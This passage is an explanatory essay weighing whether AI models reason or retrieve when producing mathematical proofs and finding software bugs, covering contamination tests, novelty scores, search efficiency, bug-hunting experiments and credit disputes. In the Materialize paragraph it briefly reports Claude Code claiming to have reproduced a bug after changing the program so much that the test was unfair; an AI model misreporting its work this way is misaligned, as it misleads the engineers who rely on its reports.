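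The hypothesis fits older models well. In 2025, Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 attempts at hard problems by OpenAI's o3-mini-high model. They found that the model was extremely knowledgeable and did more than recite from memory, but had few ideas. One said it had a few favourite approaches and made no real progress once it had exhausted them. Another compared it to a well-read student who was "unable to extend or apply" the material in a novel way.

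Some of the second First Proof results are also consistent with approximate retrieval. The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published ones. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, solutions often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A system that stitches together fragments of existing proofs would do this, because the literature contains many examples of the routine steps and perhaps none of the hard one. But people also do better on familiar kinds of problem, and students who are stuck also gloss over hard steps with words like "clearly", so these results are only modest evidence for approximate retrieval.

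Later proofs are harder to explain as recombinations of old ideas. In April 2026, Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Specialists had begun by translating the problem into probability theory. The model left it in its original form and found an argument that, according to Terence Tao, implicitly connected the numbers with probability. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention", Castelvecchi reports. If the model had simply followed the nearest examples, it would probably have begun with the same translation as the specialists.

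According to OpenAI, the model wrote the unit distance proof without Lean, so no outside checker threw away bad combinations. Fragments that merely resemble one another don't usually form a valid argument, because each has to supply exactly what the next one needs. The proof is therefore hard to explain as approximate retrieval, unless retrieval includes choosing fragments and adjusting them until they fit, which is much of what mathematicians mean by reasoning.

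Kambhampati could reply that training has made models good at this only in fields where checkers exist. Researchers could test that claim about breadth in other fields. Within mathematics, defenders of the retrieval hypothesis need to specify in advance a kind of problem that retrieval couldn't solve. Otherwise, they can describe any success as more skillful recombination.

### Is a new bug as novel as a new proof?

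Most of the bugs that AI systems have found would count as familiar types. The FFmpeg bug arose because one number had two meanings, and the OpenBSD bug because numbers wrapped around. Security researchers have known about both kinds of mistake for decades, so only the locations were new. By contrast, Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, opened up a class of attacks that few people had considered. It exploited the way processors run some instructions early, based on a guess.

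By this measure, a typical bug is less novel than the unit distance proof. But finding one can be equally strong evidence that the model didn't look up the answer, since it can't have read about a bug that nobody had reported. Even if the model knows that numbers can wrap around, it has to work out from OpenBSD's code where this causes a crash. The evidence is stronger for proprietary software such as Microsoft's SharePoint, whose source code the model probably never saw in training.

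There are exceptions. Programmers copy code between projects, so a model may have read about the same bug in another program. And some bugs take almost no inference to find, such as a missing length check in a function that resembles many others.

Finding a bug of a well-known kind may take a long chain of inference, and an original idea in mathematics may need only a short proof, so the novelty of a result is not a reliable measure of the reasoning it required. The bugs provide little evidence about whether models can invent methods, but the harder ones are good evidence that models can apply a known idea to unfamiliar material.

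### Testing for contamination

A model's training data is contaminated if it contains a problem's solution or a closely related one. If a problem is really open, the data can't contain a complete solution, but it might contain a closely related one. Researchers have three main ways to check for contamination, and each misses some cases.

One way to check for new ideas is to use problems whose solutions were published after the model's training or have never been published. For the second First Proof batch, contributors could discuss their problems only with AI services that kept no data. The organizers also tried candidate problems on several models and dropped two, one because it followed immediately from a published result and the other because it followed quickly from a reference that a model had found by searching. They still kept the geometry problem that three systems then solved by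 translating a published proof.

Dates are less reliable when people don't know everything that is already public. In the first batch, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer had forgotten about a partial proof on a personal website, and the Wayback Machine had archived it. Dates also don't settle the matter when a system can search while it works, and the systems in the second batch could fetch some papers.

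Another test is to alter the problem. Kambhampati proposed changing planning tasks in ways that make retrieval less effective, for example by giving familiar objects unfamiliar names. If the logic stays the same but the model's success rate collapses, the model was probably relying on resemblance to problems it had seen. A model that passes could still have only a narrow skill. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that matched test items in content but not in wording, which standard filters miss. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that the models hadn't trained on, but not on related benchmarks. Altering the problem is also difficult with a famous conjecture, because the new version may be just as hard and have no known answer.

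The most direct way to check whether a result is new is to search the literature. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) built a program that translates a paper's theorems into Lean and compares them with mathlib, then searches two indexes containing more than 17 million mathematical statements. Porto tried it on papers that their authors had withdrawn after learning that the results weren't new. The earlier versions of those results tended to predate online preprints and were missing from the indexes. Translation into Lean could also change a theorem's meaning. Finding no match therefore doesn't prove that a result is new.

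Searching the training data itself would be better. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for the later training stages of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data. Outsiders can't do the same for Claude or GPT.

### Scoring originality by machine

Several researchers have tried to turn the novelty of a proof into a number. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, compares the results a Lean proof relies on with those that an earlier version of mathlib would lead one to expect. The program looks up similar theorems, estimates a probability *q* for each family of results the new proof might use, and computes

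score = Σ *w* × (−log *q*)

where *w* is the weight of each family the proof does use. With equal weights of 1 and natural logarithms, a proof that uses families with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 scores about 1.6. Replace the second with a family of probability 0.01, and the score rises to 5.3.

Somani showed mathematicians pairs of topology proofs and asked which proof in each pair took the less standard approach. The program agreed with the majority on 53 of 76 pairs, and the best language-model judge agreed on 60. The program's score can't detect a new definition or an unexpected connection between familiar results, so it misses much of what makes an imported technique original.

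Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, applied a related method to Claude's earlier proof that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. They scored each of 2,399 steps on how easily an automatic prover could rebuild it from mathlib and how closely it resembled the material there, then took the lower of the two scores. By this test, 2,032 steps (85%) were highly surprising. Weighting steps by size raises the share to 96%, which they call the "invention fraction".

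The name is misleading. One of the steps rated most surprising was an inequality that John von Neumann published in 1937. It scored so high only because nobody had yet added it to mathlib. Das and Banerjee say that the fraction measures what can't be recovered from the library and is "not a count of new mathematical ideas". More encouragingly, the method also picked out an inequality that Anthropic's report had identified as the main new ingredient.

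An unusual style can also raise scores like these, even when a proof contains no original idea. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements*. It cites earlier results in which AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones. The models had almost certainly read Euclid's proofs and evidently weren't just reciting them, but a different proof of an ancient theorem may contain no new mathematics. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that formal proofs by AI achieve only 31% of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73% in mathlib, which means they tend to be longer than necessary. Somani's score assumes a reasonably direct proof, so an AI proof that uses unusual results unnecessarily may look more original than it is.

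## Search with a checker or judgement about where to look

A mathematician who reuses an old technique still has to choose it from the thousands that might apply. One way is to try candidates until a checker accepts one, and another is to judge early which approach is worth pursuing. Marcus calls the Riemann proof "brute force", which suggests that the machine mostly tried candidates, while Bubeck's talk of human-like reasoning suggests that it mostly used judgement. Both can be partly right, because people and machines combine the two methods.

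### Why blind search fails

Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with 10 options at each step, and only one of the 10³⁰ possible sequences works. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. Even if a million different sequences worked, finding one would take about 30 million years. Any system that finds long proofs must therefore prune, which means discarding most options without exploring them.

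The pruning doesn't have to be perfect. If a system picks the right option with probability *p* at each step, a single attempt at a 30-step proof succeeds with probability *p*³⁰.

| Chance of choosing well at each step | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 10³⁰ |
| 50% | about a billion |
| 80% | about 800 |
| 90% | about 24 |
| 95% | about 5 |

A system that chooses well 80% of the time is far better than chance, but on a problem that needs about 30 good choices in a row, it will still fail hundreds of times for each success, so it will look like a brute-force searcher. With random choices, hundreds of attempts would be useless. Improving from 80% to 95% would save as much time as using a computer 170 times faster.

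If a checker could detect after each step whether the proof was closer to completion, the problem would be easy, since 10 tries at each of 30 steps is only 300 tries. Lean can't do that, so the system itself has to judge which steps bring the proof closer.

Most of OpenAI's October results took a modest amount of search. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. Their upper estimate of 20 million tokens is enough for 2,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A system would have to choose well about 78% of the time to average one success in 2,000 attempts at the imaginary 30-step proof.

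### Proofs without Lean

Bubeck has said that OpenAI's model did not use Lean for the unit distance proof, and the Lean version in plby's *Erdos90* is a separate project. The model therefore can't have found the proof by generating candidates until Lean accepted one. It had to detect failing lines of argument without Lean, which is a kind of judgement, though it may have learned to do this from training with automatic checkers. People also did some of the selecting, because OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and mathematicians then checked this proof.

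Searching with Lean as a checker can't explain all of the October results either. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so a search that ran until Lean accepted the whole argument could account for at most those. The release also had errors, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

### Gowers's argument

In August, Timothy Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models rely more on search than good mathematicians do. He called OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive", but noted that nearly all the most famous AI results up to then were counterexamples. He had in mind the non-sofic group, the network-colouring result, the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture.

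Gowers doubts that models are especially good at showing that something exists, partly because the logical form of a statement is a poor guide to what mathematicians count as an example. Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes, formally begins "there is a number N such that", yet nobody would call it an example. Mathematicians also have to find things when they prove general statements, such as an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. If models were simply good at existence problems, they should be good at this too.

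Gowers also thinks that "counterexample" is too strong a word for two of the results, because it implies that people had good reason to expect the opposite. Few experts strongly believed that every group was sofic. He had once worked on the colouring problem and looked in what turned out to be the right direction.

Gowers's own explanation is that language models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they should do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. People should have the edge, for now, on problems that require digging deeper and deeper. As support, he cites a common reaction among experts, who are amazed at first and then realize that a suitable specialist with a small hint could have found the solution quite easily.

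He connects this with counterexamples by listing eight ways of looking for an example. He expects models to be well suited to four of them and suspects that three others require more judgement.

| Method | What the mathematician does | What Gowers expects it to need |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf examples | Tries standard examples one after another | Knowledge and many attempts |
| "Just-do-it" construction | Builds the object in stages, meeting one requirement at each | A standard method, common in training data |
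| Random choice | Shows that an object chosen at random has a good chance of working | Often a standard method, sometimes new ideas |
| Generic choice | Shows that the objects that fail are rare | A standard method |
| Leaving the object open | Starts proving that an unspecified object works, and notes what properties it needs | Judgement about progress |
| Trying to prove the opposite | Looks for the point where the proof fails, and builds an example there | Judgement about progress |
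| Successive approximation | Makes a guess, works out why it fails, and improves it | Judgement about progress |
| Combining standard examples | Takes products, quotients or limits of familiar objects | Gowers doesn't say |

Gowers calls the missing judgement a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is making progress. It matters most when the answer lies deep in a tree of possibilities too large to search with brute force and moderate skill. A mathematician with a good nose can prune such a tree to a manageable size.

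He gives two reasons why models might not develop judgement about where to look just by getting bigger. Published proofs leave out the searches that produced them, so a model that learns from them rarely sees which directions people abandoned or why. And a system that can explore thousands of dead ends is under less pressure to avoid them. Its methods might be extremely inefficient by human standards, and nobody would notice until it was given a problem where the number of possibilities grew too fast even for a computer.

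When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that seemed much less promising once he had thought about them. It would also report reducing his question to a narrower one, which sounded like progress "until it has happened five times" without leading to a result.

Another mathematician, Pixton (2026), describes a similar experience from that month in *Large Language Models in Math*. Pixton asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach. The model's first step contained a useful observation. The other three steps relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and Pixton spent a few days on them before finding a better argument without the model. Pixton adds that models have a low success rate on hard problems, which the famous successes obscure, and that they have more trouble with open-ended tasks, such as finding a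 good formula for something, than with proving or disproving a given statement.

These are anecdotes about models that were publicly available in August, and OpenAI's internal model was stronger. But they show that a model can produce plausible steps without being able to tell which ones are correct.

### How far the argument goes

Gowers wrote that models can prove difficult general statements as well as find counterexamples. He accepted that they might develop a nose for where to look through training within a year or two, and he expected them to improve very quickly. He admitted that he might seem to be "desperately clinging" to a hope that humans will keep contributing.

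His point about hidden searches applies best to a model that only imitates published text. Reasoning models also learn from their own attempts, and Gowers thinks people learn research skills in a similar way, by doing. But a reward for the final answer doesn't penalize wasted effort, and practice on problems with known answers may teach a model little about when to abandon an approach to an open problem. Gowers suggests penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends or for taking answers from the literature.

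Intuition about where to look can also lead experts away from the answer, as it did with the unit distance problem. Jacob Tsimerman had considered the growing number systems that solved the problem, but gave up on them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he says that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. A system that rules out fewer approaches will waste more effort, but it will sometimes find answers where experts have learned not to look.

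Gowers would like to test his idea, though he thinks it would be hard. When a model produces what looks like a deep idea, it may have found a similar argument in the literature, in which case someone else did the deep thinking. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have been exposed to less of the literature, to see whether the problems they solve have something in common.

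Gowers would accept that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem, which concerns how large certain sets can be if they contain no three points in a line. The new bound was far better than the old ones, the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a flurry of further work followed. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that if a model produces such a proof, people will argue about whether the method was already in the training data.

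### The proofs that came later

The pattern that Gowers noticed did not last. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Models may still be especially good at finding counterexamples, since nobody knows how many of the roughly 4,000 problems have one. If only a tenth do, 21% is a high share.

Gowers was writing about the most famous results, and among those the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a better reply to him. The hypothesis concerns every zero of the zeta function, so no single example could prove it, and the proof is 199 pages long. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. After October, nobody could reasonably say that AI's best theorems were weaker than its best counterexamples.

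The proof meets part of Gowers's cap-set standard. It far surpassed earlier results, which had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing region at the edge of the strip, and other papers have already built on it. It is more doubtful that the method is surprising. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for isolating primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

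The proof also doesn't show how efficiently the model searched. OpenAI says that the proof didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. A system with mediocre judgement about where to look might find such a proof if it had a great deal of hardware. But its judgement can't be too bad, because extra hardware soon stops making up for poor choices as a proof gets longer. If the system has a 50% chance of choosing each step correctly, every ten extra steps multiply the work by about a thousand.

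The full Riemann proof is stronger evidence that the model can solve difficult problems, but it tells us less about the model's own judgement. People had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it fits Gowers's description of a problem where success depends on pruning. However, some of that pruning came from Levent Alpöge's guidance. Claude's failed attempt in the summer is consistent with this guidance having been important, although OpenAI's October result, which appeared after that attempt, may also have helped.

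Claude also made at least one important choice of direction when it suggested imitating Stepanov's repeated counting with a chain of theta lifts. This seems more like judgement about where to look than like trying standard examples in turn. The available account leaves out how many other suggestions Claude made and how many of them Alpöge rejected. Gowers wrote that it would be a good sign of models reaching human level on many more problems if they produced new and surprising methods that, with hindsight, "come to seem beautiful and natural". Mathematicians can't apply that test to the Riemann proof until they understand it.

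### Bugs that set off no alarm

In software, a good signal of success can make up for poor judgement. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors in an earlier bug hunt because they are fairly easy to confirm. But a model may still need judgement to decide where to look. In a case described by VentureBeat, fuzzing and manual analysis had found no bugs in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude then read the project's history and found a past fix that added a missing bounds check to one use of a function. From this, it inferred that other uses might need the same check. It found one without the check in a different file and confirmed the bug by building an input that crashed the program.

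Logic bugs don't provide such a signal. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives a simple example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern ".abb|b" means either any character followed by "abb", or just "b". In the text "zabb", an old version of the library returned "b" as the first match instead of "zabb". Nothing crashed, and a general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it couldn't check whether the answer was right. A fuzzer that matklad wrote for this kind of library found another bug and then this one, though matklad admits that it helps to know in advance which bug you are looking for.

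Anthropic's experiment of December 2026 tested how well models find logic bugs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a set of 21 historical bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers compared four methods:

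- agentic code review, in which the model explores the source code, guesses what might be wrong and tests its guesses;
- informal correctness proofs, in which the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, and looks for places where the argument fails;
- fuzzing with checks that the model writes;
- symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and works out which inputs would break a rule.

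The model received the faulty code but not the fix. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as found if any of them made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. The grader scored the inputs only after the run had ended, so the model couldn't use the scores to tell whether it was getting closer. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program was breaking. Each method had three runs at each bug and needed to succeed in only one.

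| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The methods that generate inputs mechanically did badly. Even the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution overstate its performance, because the model found them while reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two. These results are hard to explain as trial and error against a checker. The researchers assumed that an input that exposed a bug reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule. An input could also expose a bug by luck, but the poor results for fuzzing suggest that this is rare.

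Mythos 5 found nearly every bug when it had the rule, but about half at best without it, so working out what a program is supposed to do was a large part of the difficulty. Newer models are better at this. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that some of that improvement may come from memorization, because the bugs were public and the newer models can recall some of them. The previously unknown bugs that Anthropic found in other software are better evidence. One, in a macOS helper program that runs with full privileges, could have let any local user change who owned system files and take control of the machine. Another, in the open-source hardware security module Caliptra, let an attacker swap the firmware after the module had checked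 it but before it was loaded. Claude also found several dozen ways to break the safety guarantees of the Rust compiler.

The informal proofs revealed more than 100 errors in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the core of the operating system. In one error, present since 2020, the verifier correctly treated a certain kind of pointer, a number that gives a location in memory, as never zero, but it applied this rule to a comparison of only 32 bits of the number. Those bits can all be zero even if the whole number isn't, so the verifier could approve a program that read memory unsafely. Finding this error required recognizing that a true rule did not apply to a particular case, without a crash to show where the problem was.

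Antipov reports that the models also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the test projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The known ones, at least, show that the models found real problems beyond the 21 that the researchers had chosen.

Models still benefit from a good way to confirm what they find. Engineers at the database company Materialize used LLMs to find hundreds of bugs that its extensive tests had missed. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* calls the existing test frameworks "an essential oracle" for verifying such bugs. Claude Code sometimes claimed to have reproduced a bug after changing the program so much that the test was unfair. At other times it misjudged when to give up, the skill Gowers calls a nose, and was ready to abandon a real bug until an engineer spotted its mistake.

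### Luck and low overlap

If models had excellent judgement about where to look, one might expect different models to find many of the same bugs. The security company Echo found very little overlap when it ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness and validation process (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and other unsuitable reports. Of these issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

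Luck could produce this pattern. Suppose the projects contained 288 issues, all equally easy to find, and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding any particular issue. On average, 100 issues would be found by exactly one model, 20 by two models, and 1.3 by all three. The 288 and the one in six were chosen to fit Echo's first two numbers, so only the match with the last number is a test. The assumptions are also too simple, since Mythos found more than the others overall. But the calculation shows that models can have low overlap without having different specialities. It also suggests that many issues remained unfound, about 170 in this example.

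Different habits could produce the same pattern if, say, one model concentrated on how a program reads files and another on how it checks passwords. Running each model several times on the same code would help separate the two explanations. If two runs of Mythos shared as few findings as Mythos and GPT did, luck alone could explain the difference between models. If they shared most of their findings, the models would be looking in systematically different places. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD suggests that luck can matter a great deal within one model, because only one of about a thousand runs found the 27-year-old bug.

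Low overlap shows that none of the three models searched thoroughly and that they didn't prioritize the same issues. It doesn't show that they were guessing blindly, because two competent inspectors with an hour each in a large, badly built house might also list different faults.

The severity ratings that Echo checked are more direct evidence of the models' weak judgement. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues as high or critical, but testing confirmed only 31 at high severity. One issue was in a JavaScript package with more than 350 million monthly downloads. GLM rated it critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT considered it documented behaviour, not a flaw. Echo rated it low after testing. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude's severity ratings much more often, though on a sample that may not be typical.

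## How much is the model's own work

A discovery is evidence about a model only to the extent that the model made it. People choose the problem and may steer the work, and the model uses a harness, libraries and checkers that other people have already built.

Asking who made the difficult choices is more useful than giving each contributor a percentage. Percentages don't work because a proof may have needed both a mathematician and a model. Removing either one would leave no proof, so by that measure each is responsible for all of it.

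### Alpöge and Claude

Levent Alpöge says the division of labour on the Riemann hypothesis changed over time. Alpöge steered at first, but Claude later left Alpöge "in awe" tens of times, according to the note that Mowshowitz quotes. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain of theta lifts. The decision to use a chain at all may have been joint, since Alpöge writes that earlier ideas "led us" to it. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is an OpenAI result, so a rival company's model may have supplied part of the starting point.

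This is a short account by one participant, who works for Anthropic, and other mathematicians can't yet check it against the proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, draws a conclusion from Alpöge's role:

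1. Claude could not have proved the hypothesis without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.
2. Artificial general intelligence would not have needed that guidance.
3. The proof therefore doesn't mean that artificial general intelligence has arrived.

The first premise is plausible. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Claude had almost no mathematical guidance in its summer attempt, which failed and improved a known bound only as an "unintended byproduct", in Anthropic's words. The employee who set the task mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". But the later attempt could also draw on OpenAI's October result. A fair test of Alpöge's importance would give the same model the same starting material and leave Alpöge out.

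The second premise is reasonable if artificial general intelligence means a system that can match the best people at everything, but general reasoning is a lower standard. Mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, which doesn't mean they can't reason. Both a narrow system and a general reasoner as good as a strong mathematician would probably have needed help, so Claude's need for help does little to show which kind of system it is. Marcus's argument is therefore a weak one against general reasoning, though it is a good reply to people who think the proof shows that AI can now do without human experts.

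Defenders of the model can reply that Alpöge wrote little or none of the proof. This is almost certainly true of the code. Williams thinks that its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. Even over a full year, Alpöge would have had to write more than 46,000 lines a day, but the amount of code doesn't show who had the ideas.

### Students, computers and hints

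A result can be evidence of ability even if it was produced with help. A doctoral student's adviser, for example, often chooses the problem, suggests a method and warns against hopeless approaches. Even if the student could not have finished without this help, the thesis is still evidence that the student can do mathematics. It is weaker evidence if the adviser supplied the key idea and the student filled in routine calculations.

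In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than they could have checked by hand. They were reasoning, even though they couldn't have finished without the machine. The computer did most of the work, but few people would say it was reasoning, because it followed a procedure that people had written. The amount of work a machine does is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and the 17 million lines don't by themselves show that Claude was reasoning.

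Nobody gave Claude a procedure for proving the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude made choices that Alpöge had not foreseen. Such choices are the evidence of ability, and guidance weakens that evidence only to the extent that the person giving it makes some of the choices for the model. Gowers's way of counting hints gives a rough idea of how much. A hint that picks out one of a thousand equally promising approaches can cut the search by up to a factor of a thousand. Alpöge's early guidance may have narrowed the search much more than that, but a great deal of mathematics remained.

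Earlier mathematicians also helped, by producing what the model learned from. The mathematician Nestor Guillen argues that people should see a language model's new mathematical ideas as a source of communal pride. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, follows researchers who regard large models as a "cultural and social technology" for using knowledge that other people have accumulated. Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, agrees that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" in its unit distance proof, but thinks that no human should get credit for the solution itself. The two views are compatible because Guillen is talking about where the material came from, and Gowers about who put it together. Claude also relied on earlier work in mathlib, but this matters mainly for whether its ability extends to fields without such a library.

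### Results with less steering

Marcus's objection doesn't apply to the unit distance proof. OpenAI's staff chose the collection of problems, and people checked and tidied the result, but the model reportedly produced the mathematics in one attempt. Nobody told it to look for a counterexample or to use number fields.

The Jacobian counterexample may be a similar case. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew suggested the problem and that Alpöge thanked Claude for working on it during the football World Cup final. That suggests Claude worked with little supervision, though it doesn't show what instructions Claude received.

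Models have solved well-known problems with little steering, so they probably needed help with the Riemann hypothesis because it is difficult, rather than because they can never choose a direction for themselves.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The most bitter argument about who did what concerns fluid equations. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to make such equations break down by applying an outside force. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Alpöge, working privately and using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge found that a smooth force could make the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and says that no language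 model proposed it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the work. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved and decided to try their new model on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, some of which looked for a proof and others for a breakdown. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the groups' best ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

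Bubeck and Buckmaster disagree about how much people contributed to the proof. Sébastien Bubeck messaged Alpöge that the model had produced it "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue, because a whole team had worked on the problem, started the model on easier problems and used an enormous amount of computing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics.

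Both men could be right. OpenAI's own account confirms that staff did much more than paste in a problem, but the help it describes was mostly management. Staff made an important decision about where to search when they moved agents to the most promising problem, but this did not tell the agents how to make a fluid break down. The agents also worked on every version of the problem, so they didn't need anyone to tell them which one could be solved.

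A more serious question is whether the pair's unpublished work reached the model. Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. The company "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

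The proofs don't settle whether the pair's drafts influenced the model's training. Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. The agents' Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The agents could have learned that method without the drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If the drafts did influence training, the result would be weaker evidence of the model's ability, but still substantial, since the pair had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the model would have had to go well beyond what they wrote.

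Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, raises another possibility, that knowing a solution exists is now enough to start an expensive search. He estimates that the tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A rumour that a solution exists encourages people to keep going, but it contains no mathematics. This rumour was also wrong about Navier–Stokes, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only the Euler problem.

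The rest of the dispute is about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. Bubeck denies trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't author. He has apologized for the remark about careers. The Next Web notes that no one has independently tested either account.

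Who deserves credit for a result is partly a separate question from who had the ability to produce it. David Holmes, a co-author of a declaration on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally been the person who has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and answers questions about the work. A model can't take responsibility as a person can, but that doesn't show whether it had the idea.

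In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

### Small models and isolated code

In software, some sceptics give most of the credit to the harness, the system around the model. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, argues that this system matters more than the model. In April, he reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* giving smaller, cheaper models some of the code in which Claude Mythos Preview had found its best-known bugs.

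One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which copied data from the network into a space that could be too small. All eight models found it, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each token. But Fort had picked out the faulty function and told the models that the length of the data came from the network. This gave them the flaw's location and a strong hint about what to look for.

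At a reader's suggestion, Fort also tested whether models could tell when the bug had been fixed. Six models saw the faulty and repaired code three times each. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but most had trouble recognizing that the repaired code was fixed. The table shows how they did on the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug too, which depends on numbers wrapping around.

| Model | Times it accepted the repaired FreeBSD code | Did it explain the OpenBSD bug? |
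|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | No |

The last three models called the FreeBSD code vulnerable whether or not the bug was there, so their warnings were not evidence that a bug existed. But their explanations of the faulty code described the right kind of overflow, so the models weren't answering at random.

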